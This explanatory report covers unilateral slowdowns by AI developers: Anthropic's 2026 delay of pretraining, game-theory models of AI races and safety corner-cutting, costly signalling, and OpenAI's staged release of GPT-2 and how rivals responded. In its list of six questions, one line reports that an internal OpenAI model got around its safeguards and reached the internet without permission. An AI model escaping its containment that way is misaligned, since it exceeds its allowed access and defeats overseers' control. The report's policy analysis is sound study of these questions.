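# Unilateral slowdowns by AI developers: the cases, the reasons given and the effect on competitors

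## What counts as a unilateral slowdown and how its effect can be judged

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend), and that the company's existing models stayed on sale. No law required the delay, and competitors such as OpenAI and Google remained free to carry on.

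A *unilateral slowdown* is a delay, limit or halt that one AI developer adopts without a law requiring it or an agreement that binds its rivals. The cases run from 2019, when OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages, to a cluster of pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. People who favour such steps want time to find a model's faults before anyone gets hurt. The standard worry is that a rival will keep working, take the lead and release the same technology with less care. Evidence about how rivals behave can test that worry, though it is harder to interpret than one might expect.

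### What the term leaves out

A waiting period is a unilateral slowdown if a developer adopts it alone, but not if the law requires it of every developer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a unilateral wait as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier (the highest capability that any developer has reached), it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. That longer wait would not be unilateral, since American rivals could not use it to pull ahead.

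In a joint agreement, rivals commit to each other that they will slow down. Anthropic raised the idea of one in June 2026. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic said the leading labs would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Fortune (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's senior leaders later signed a letter calling for more coordination on pace. But a call for coordination commits nobody, so any slowdown by a signatory afterwards still counts as unilateral.

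Ordinary product delays are common. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but in November of that year Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* attributed this to an industry-wide trend of delays and disappointing results, and nobody presented it as caution.

The reason a company gives distinguishes a slowdown on safety grounds from an ordinary delay, so this boundary is less firm than the other two. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the key passage of Amodei's announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong. A commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a sham pause announced so publicly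 would probably bring out a whistleblower. Neither commenter had inside knowledge. Cases therefore have to be classified by the stated reason, and whether to believe that reason is a separate question.

### Where in development a company can stop

A developer can halt or delay a model at any stage of its development or release, and the consequences differ a good deal between stages. Pretraining can take months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, and a large part of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The company and outside groups then test the model, and by this time the company's own engineers may already be using it to write code and run experiments. The company may then release the model to selected users before making it generally available.

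Pretraining used to take most of the computing power that went into a model. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. If that is roughly right, a company that stops only pretraining can keep most of its chips busy. The effect comes later, because the rest of the work on the next generation builds on the pretrained model and is delayed if pretraining starts late.

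A delay just before release hurts a developer's finances immediately. According to an argument that Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors match it and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

Internal use is the stage outsiders most easily overlook. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches adds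 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that METR called the staff evidence very hard to interpret. Even the low end of the range matters here, because a company that withholds a finished model from customers but gives it to its engineers may develop AI faster, despite losing sales.

Withholding a release is different from slowing down research. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, capabilities grow as fast as before when labs keep building and only delay release. Anthropic's waiting period is an attempt to slow internal use directly. Its November announcement affected several stages at once, but not all of its work. Anthropic put off pretraining, postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while tests continued, but smaller research projects went on, according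 to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

### How close the competitors are

A six-week delay matters more when the nearest rival is close behind, as Anthropic's is. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far below at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic was therefore at the front of the field, at least among public models, when it announced its delay.

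The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By either measure, a six-week slowdown is a real concession, about as long as a model typically holds the lead.

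The usual estimate is that Chinese developers are about seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI gives that as the average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. Both figures may be too low, because the usual method compares public release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, as a personal estimate.

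Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, overlap heavily with the Chinese ones. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in the middle of the year, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap seems to have grown since then. In October Mantell and Stewart reported six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a possible gap of nine months. It also cited another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best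 Chinese model, scored 47.

By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small difference in scores can still mean a long lag if the trailing developer needs half a year to make up the last few points, and the figure predates the autumn's models. Estimates in months are also uncertain, because models arrive in steps and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the estimated lag depends on whether one compares the Chinese model with the next American model above, the next one below, or a smooth line through them all. "About seven months"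 is probably accurate to within a couple of months.

### What can happen to everyone else

The simplest possibility is that a slowdown has no effect on rivals. They have their own budgets, chips and release schedules, which a competitor's six-week delay may not change.

A second possibility is that rivals gain ground, by reaching a capability first or by winning customers who would have bought the delayed model. In a September 2026 passage that Qian quotes, Amodei accepted that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. But Chinese labs also learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs (*distillation*), and ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. If American companies all release later, the followers have less to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. This effect is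 much weaker when a single company holds back, because the followers can study its competitors' models instead.

Rivals may also copy the restraint, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he thinks this works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practices. He concedes that a responsible company has more influence on rivals when it leads, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats this as the central issue, because a company that races to set an example induces others to race as well.

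Finally, a slowdown may lead governments to act. When a company gives up revenue over a risk, legislators find the risk harder to dismiss, and Amodei used his announcement to outline a federal law. Political pressure can also work against a slowdown. 80,000 Hours recalled that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

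These outcomes can occur together. One rival might match a pause while another uses it to catch up and a third never notices.

### What would have happened anyway

Judging whether a slowdown had any of these effects means comparing what rivals did with what they would have done without it, and only the first can be observed. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reportedly pushed back its release schedule in late November 2026, at about the time Anthropic announced its own delay. Tom's Hardware attributed Zhipu's delay to a shortage of chips after the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms. Zhipu would presumably have delayed its releases whatever Anthropic did, though the dates alone could suggest that it was following Anthropic's example.

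The same mistake is possible in the other direction. If another company overtook Anthropic in January 2027, that would be little evidence that the pause was responsible, because the median leader lasts about seven weeks with or without a pause. Stronger evidence would be a rival changing a date it had already set, or internal records of its managers discussing the competitor's delay, but outsiders seldom see either.

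Since the effect is so hard to isolate, it helps to put the same six questions to every case.

1. **What did the developer hold back?** A training run, internal use, a release to everyone, or perhaps one dangerous function of a model.
2. **For how long?** The length depends on the original date, which the public often never knew. Some delays also have no fixed end. Anthropic said that it would extend its own if safety progress by January fell short.
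3. **What triggered it?** OpenAI delayed training in September 2026 after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz noted. Anthropic said that no incident lay behind its decision in November.
4. **What reason did the developer give?** This can differ from the trigger. A break-in may set off a pause whose stated purpose is far broader than preventing another one.
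5. **Who outside the company could check?** Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November start date, Tech Trenches objects, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining begins. The blog does allow that the delay also appeared in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.
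6. **What did rivals do next?** Here the dates matter, and so does any sign of what the rivals had already planned.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this list. Mathematical models of technology races show when a rival should speed up or hold back, but not which of their assumptions fit the AI industry in 2026. Case histories establish the order of events and sometimes include a rival's own account of why it moved. Company documents, read alongside their critics, show the stated reasons and the commercial incentives, but motive remains a matter of judgement. Release records show how soon others reached a capability that one developer had held back. Only forecasts and simulations give a numerical estimate of what would have happened if nobody had slowed down, and that estimate is no better than its assumptions. Comparing safety policies across companies can show whether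 a promise spread, but it is harder to establish whether the practice spread too, because that requires access to the inside of each company.

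## What theories of technology races predict when one developer slows down

Suppose a developer would reach a new capability L months before anyone else but holds it back for D months. If its rivals carry on as before, the capability's first release by any developer is delayed by L or D months, whichever is smaller. This rule is simple arithmetic and doesn't come from a published model, but it is a useful baseline because theories of technology races are mostly claims about how rivals would change their behavior.

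If a developer with a two-month lead delays a capability by four months, the capability becomes available only two months later than it otherwise would, and the developer ends up two months behind its nearest competitor. Without the delay, the leader would offer the capability on 1 March and the competitor on 1 May. With the delay, the leader offers it on 1 July, but the competitor still offers it on 1 May.

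Suppose a leader due to reach a capability on 1 March delays by four months, and its nearest rival is due to reach it on 1 May. If the rival keeps to its schedule, the capability arrives two months later than it would have without the delay. If the rival sees an opening and finishes a month early, the capability arrives only one month later, and if the rival speeds up by more than two months, it arrives sooner than if nobody had slowed down. If the rival takes an extra month, the capability arrives three months later, and if it takes two extra months or more, the delay has its full four-month effect. A leader can therefore postpone a capability by up to the length of its lead without help, but any further postponement depends on its rivals. With the seven-week lead that is typical on Epoch AI's index, a six-week delay could have its full effect even if rivals ignored it, while most of a six-month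 delay would have no effect.

### When several developers decide separately

With more than two developers, the date depends on the first one that chooses not to wait. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any single member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member cares only about the common good, estimates the step's value with some random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, each member goes ahead by mistake with some probability p, and the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

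The chance that somebody acts rises quickly as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, the step is moderately harmful and each member has about a 16% chance of misjudging it. With four members, the chance that somebody acts is about half. The group acts too often even though no member is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic member decides for all. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

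Suppose five AI developers have a model that they ought to withhold, and each withholds it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so at least one releases it in about two cases out of three. If one of the five were certain to withhold it, the chance would rise by only eight percentage points, to 0.8^4, or about 41%. For a 90% chance that all five withhold it, each would have to do so with a probability of about 98%.

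This result depends mostly on the assumption that developers judge independently, which fits the industry badly. Developers read each other's safety reports and hire each other's staff. If all five always judged alike, they would all withhold 80% of the time. A company that holds a model back and explains why may also change its rivals' estimates, which the theory does not allow for. The assumption of good intentions, by contrast, understates the chance of a release, since a developer that stands to profit from one is more likely to go ahead than one that is merely mistaken.

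Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of a group share their evidence, defer to a vote, or each demand a higher estimate before acting. In their worked case, a lone agent can act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, measured in standard deviations of the error. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw inherent in all agents. That seems right, and Bostrom and colleagues also accept that agents who allow for the problem can largely escape it. They also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted.

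The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone to take part, as a joint pause does, because any one member can then block it. The developer least worried about the risk is therefore likely to release first if each company decides alone, and to block a joint pause by staying out.

### Why rivals might cut safety

So far no developer has changed course because of the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which all developers respond to their competitors, and later work on AI races often starts from this model.

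In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 minus its *enmity*, e. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

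In a race between two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, which both teams know, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would score 0.9. The other team could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. That would leave it with only about a 10% chance of success, but at enmity 1 it prefers this to letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.4, the size of its lead, and it then wins with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to undercut it is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

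If each team knows only its own capability, the team with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.7 when μ is 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because they would gain no more than they would lose by taking a risk. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ at 2 and averages over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
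|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility usually increase the risk in this model. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. But when enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer than private information. With private information and a high μ, adding teams can reduce the risk because it makes a weak team less likely to win.

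A developer that slows down for safety is like a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows. The paper does not work through this case, but the result follows from its payoffs. If the leader with 1.4 insists on complete safety and the other team knows it, the second team wins at a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster is about 40% instead of 60%. The leader loses the race, but the outcome is safer because the winner did not have to take as much risk. This depends on the second team believing the leader. If it expects the leader to cut corners as usual, it may sacrifice far more safety than it needs to.

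This model assumes a race with one finish, one prize and one choice of safety level, whereas AI companies in 2026 keep overtaking one another. Developers in the model also cannot respond to a rival's slowdown. Real developers know less about each other than the full-information case assumes, since they can test rivals' released systems but not the ones still in-house.

### When holding back pays

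Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treat the same pressures as a problem of trust in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They describe responsible development as a *collective action problem*, in which all companies would be better off if all took care, but each has reason to expect to do better by cutting corners. They count willingness to delay a release until tests show it to be safe as part of responsible development. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else.

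Call the value to a company a if both it and its rival take care, b if it alone takes care, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival taking care. Taking care is then rational when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's payoff is 4 if both companies take care (a), 0 if only it takes care (b), 3 if only it cuts corners (c) and 2 if both cut corners (d). The company should take care if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If something raises b from 0 to 1, so that being the only careful company hurts less, a likelihood of one-half is enough. But if c is 5, the company does better by cutting corners whatever the rival does, which economists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

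Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more if everyone takes care, lose less by taking care alone, gain less by exploiting the others, and lose more if nobody takes care. A close race worsens several of these conditions at once, because a small advantage is then enough to overtake a rival. Regulation and liability help by changing the gains and losses. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also want to be first, do not race to the bottom on safety.

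A unilateral slowdown works mainly by building trust. It gives rivals evidence that the company will take care, which should raise p, the probability they assign to that. It won't change the choice of a rival whose payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, at least in a single round. Cooperation is easier in repeated rounds, because each side can reward or punish what the other did last time, so the paper's one-round model is probably too pessimistic for an industry that releases models every few weeks. The paper also acknowledges that its model treats care as all or nothing and assumes companies understand each other's actions perfectly. The model further assumes that being first is worth a good deal. That may not be true if followers can copy cheaply, in which case a company loses less by waiting.

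### Models in which firms can respond

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how two firms would respond to each other without an agreement to pause. They start from an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

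In one model of a technology race, two firms advance at the same speed until one stops, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe. Each firm weighs how much a little more development would add to its profits against the chance that it would end them. If another month of development adds 3% to all future profits and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. If the risk is 4%, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too.

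When firms see each other's decisions immediately, one can stop once continuing is not worth the risk even against a rival that stands still, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels faster, each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms suspect that their rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and better monitoring can at first make things worse because it gives each firm less to lose by waiting for the other to stop.

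Real pauses are temporary, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows for this by letting firms choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Danger begins when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

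The outcome depends on how the effective risk compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gains if both race instead of keeping to the safe pace. Below it, both firms race. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up if it slows to the safe pace while its rival races. Above it, constant racing is not worthwhile even against a rival that never slows down, and a leader gains from pausing briefly on its own. Between the cutoffs, racing and restraint are both equilibria.

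One of the paper's examples lies in that middle range, with a risk of 0.9 between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5). A firm slightly ahead slows to the safe pace. If its rival also expects restraint, both firms keep to that pace permanently once the rival catches up. If the rival expects a race, the leader loses about 1.5% of the value it would have had from racing on. Only the firms' expectations differ between the two cases.

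In both cases, the follower runs at full speed until it has caught up. A rival that speeds ahead during a pause may therefore never slow down, or may slow down as soon as it draws level. An observer can hardly tell which from the first weeks after a real pause. This matters for reading the case histories, because people tend to judge a pause by what competitors did straight away.

Hidden AI models make restraint harder here because a firm can build a lead during months of secret development, before deployment reveals its progress and its rival can respond. With g at one-half, four secret months are worth a lead of two months at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators such as METR. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information has the opposite effect, because the teams in their model choose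 once and cannot respond. Developers in 2026 act repeatedly and react to each other's announcements, so the newer theoretical models seem the better guide on this point.

Another model predicts more directly that competitors will imitate a slowdown. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people across most mental work. As the number of firms grows, they put more into speed and less into safety. Past a certain number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, the model predicts that its competitors will slow down too, according to the University of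 Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the paper that draws on interviews with two of its authors.

In all these models, the firms agree on how great the danger is and know that a disaster would ruin them all. This assumption probably matters more than the models' mathematics. Actual developers publicly disagree about the danger, and one that considers it small will keep racing when a rival pauses, unless the pause changes its mind. Safety research in the September model also advances at a fixed rate, although companies often pause in order to speed it up. If a pause does speed up the research, the model understates the pause's value.

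Whether a developer is ahead or behind when it slows down may also matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which considers two states rather than two companies, notes that the leader may pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a two-player game. In each round, a player moves either one step safely, at a small cost, or one and a half steps unsafely. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which it has a 20% chance of ending each time, and whoever is ahead at the end takes a prize of 100. A player who always moves safely loses the prize to one who moves unsafely even once. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, explains that unsafe moves also raise a player's own risk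 of a setback.

If falling behind drives people to take risks, a leader's slowdown puts less pressure on the rival to take them, because the rival is no longer so far behind, but more pressure on the leader if the rival then overtakes. Stylised games are weak evidence about companies, and in this game an unsafe move endangers only the player who makes it.

### Making a slowdown believable

Several of these predictions depend on the rival believing that a slowdown is real. Words alone may not convince it, because a company would like its rivals to relax whether or not it has slowed down. Political scientists have long studied this problem between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* observes that bad outcomes, including war, can follow when the parties cannot send credible signals. A *costly signal* is an action whose downsides would deter someone who did not mean it.

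*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea of costly signals to AI, including the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic around the launch of ChatGPT. It distinguishes four types of costly signal by when and how the sender incurs the cost.

A sender *ties its hands* when it makes a public commitment that would be costly to break. A clause in a company's safety policy that says when it will stop training is an example, though a weak one if the company can rewrite the policy. The sender accepts *sunk costs* at the start and cannot recover them, as with sales lost during a delay. It pays *installment costs* over time, as when a company gives outside inspectors continuing access to its work, and rivals can see whether the access continues. *Reducible costs* also come at the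 start, but the sender can recover them later. For example, research into how a model reaches its answers may eventually lead to a better product.

Anthropic's six-week postponement mixes these types. The announcement and the stock-market prospectus tie the company's hands to some degree. It is harder to judge how much the company gave up. If the LessWrong commenter's suspicion about the training schedule is right, it gave up little, and rivals should not infer much from the delay.

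CSET warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. A developer that delays may also lose sales to its rivals, so giving up more sales makes the delay more convincing but gives rivals more to gain by carrying on. Access for outside inspectors largely avoids this problem, because the developer pays for it without handing over customers. It also lets rivals learn sooner whether the slowdown is real.

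## Language, image and voice models withheld or released in stages, 2019 to 2025

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text, and declined to release it. AI researchers usually published their models for anyone to use, so the refusal started an argument that lasted most of the year. The case is still one of the best documented slowdowns, because OpenAI reported on each stage and several other groups tried to build the same model in the meantime.

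### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. The company published a paper on its method and a version less than a tenth of that size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, post fake or abusive content on social media, and send spam. Even on familiar topics, the model wrote a reasonable sample only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

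OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. Dario Amodei, who announced Anthropic's delay in 2026, co-wrote the post.

In May the company replaced its refusal with a plan for a *staged release*, in which it would publish larger and larger versions, with time between them to watch for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, lists the sizes and months.

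| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), so it had withheld it for almost nine months. At each step OpenAI considered how easily people could use the new version, how soon others might publish something similar, and whether anyone had misused the previous one. Rivals' progress influenced the schedule from early on. In May OpenAI justified the second release partly by saying that many others could already train a model of that strength.

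A few outsiders got the full model earlier. OpenAI formed partnerships with Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Its standard agreement allowed a partner to use the model only for approved research. The partner had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

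### What the monitoring found

OpenAI divided possible abusers into three groups: unskilled individuals, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as state-backed hackers. It then watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns.

People on these forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse and only a handful of explicit plans. They noted that the people involved understood little about machine learning, and they attributed the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement. OpenAI's warning may therefore have created some of the interest it later monitored. By November, Solaiman and colleagues considered the threat from less skilled groups less immediate than they had first thought. They could not say the same of governments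 or sophisticated criminals, whose work is much harder to detect, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, showed people news stories written by GPT-2 to test whether such misuse would work. When the researchers picked the best samples, readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75%, statistically similar to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up that used unselected samples, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. OpenAI said the small difference between the two larger versions made it more willing to release the full model.

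The Middlebury researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-2, training the finished model further on texts from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology, and their output was harder for software to recognise. OpenAI built a detector that identified the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. A platform using it to check millions of human posts would wrongly flag many of them. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable system might need at least 99.9% accuracy.

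OpenAI therefore released the full model knowing that misuse was possible and detection unreliable. It was confident mainly because it had seen no attempts at misuse. That is reasonable evidence about the smaller versions the public already had, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had released the largest one in February, when public attention was at its height.

### How other developers responded

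Before its announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other labs would publish similar systems. Asking them hardly helped because most researchers keep unfinished work private, and Solaiman and colleagues were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". By August the company had nevertheless spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 in some form, none of which had yet published a full-size copy.

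Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, nearly released his own version of GPT-2. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on computing power that Google gave him, announced that he would publish it on 1 July, and invited people to argue him out of it. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff did not persuade him, but a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, then did. The researcher's argument was less about GPT-2 itself than about the future. It held that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns.

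The public lost very little from Leahy's decision, as he acknowledged. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he compared his model with GPT-2 on standard tests of text prediction, where a lower score is better. On one, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one and partly because releasing it would have undercut his argument. Before deciding, he compared his judgement with other people's, as Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who could act alone to do.

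In August, shortly after OpenAI released a half-size version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. They thought many others could do the same, so withholding their copy would protect nobody. They also argued that defenders needed large language models because these were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

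By this measure, OpenAI's lead was about six months from the announcement. Its delay of almost nine months therefore postponed public access to a model of this strength by only about six, consistent with the rule that a slowdown has no further effect once the nearest rival catches up. OpenAI probably shortened its own lead by publishing the method in a paper, which showed others what to build and that it would work.

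The Brown students built on code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had designed to write and detect fake news. The Grover team first held back its larger versions, gave other researchers early access and discussed the risks with OpenAI. It then released them, arguing that the largest Grover could recognise text from Grover models 92% of the time. The team's staged release thus made it easier for the Brown students to cut short OpenAI's staged release. *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019) proposed that reviewers of research papers might in future vote on whether a model should become public.

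Hugging Face, which hosts and develops language software, also decided not to release some of its internal models. The start-up AI21 Labs offered a version of its text generator only as large as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. The software company Salesforce released its large model, CTRL, but included an analysis of its possible effects on society. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Grover team had explicitly adopted its staged approach. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also described Grover's release as staged. This is better evidence of imitation than there is in most cases, though none of these groups gave up much money by waiting.

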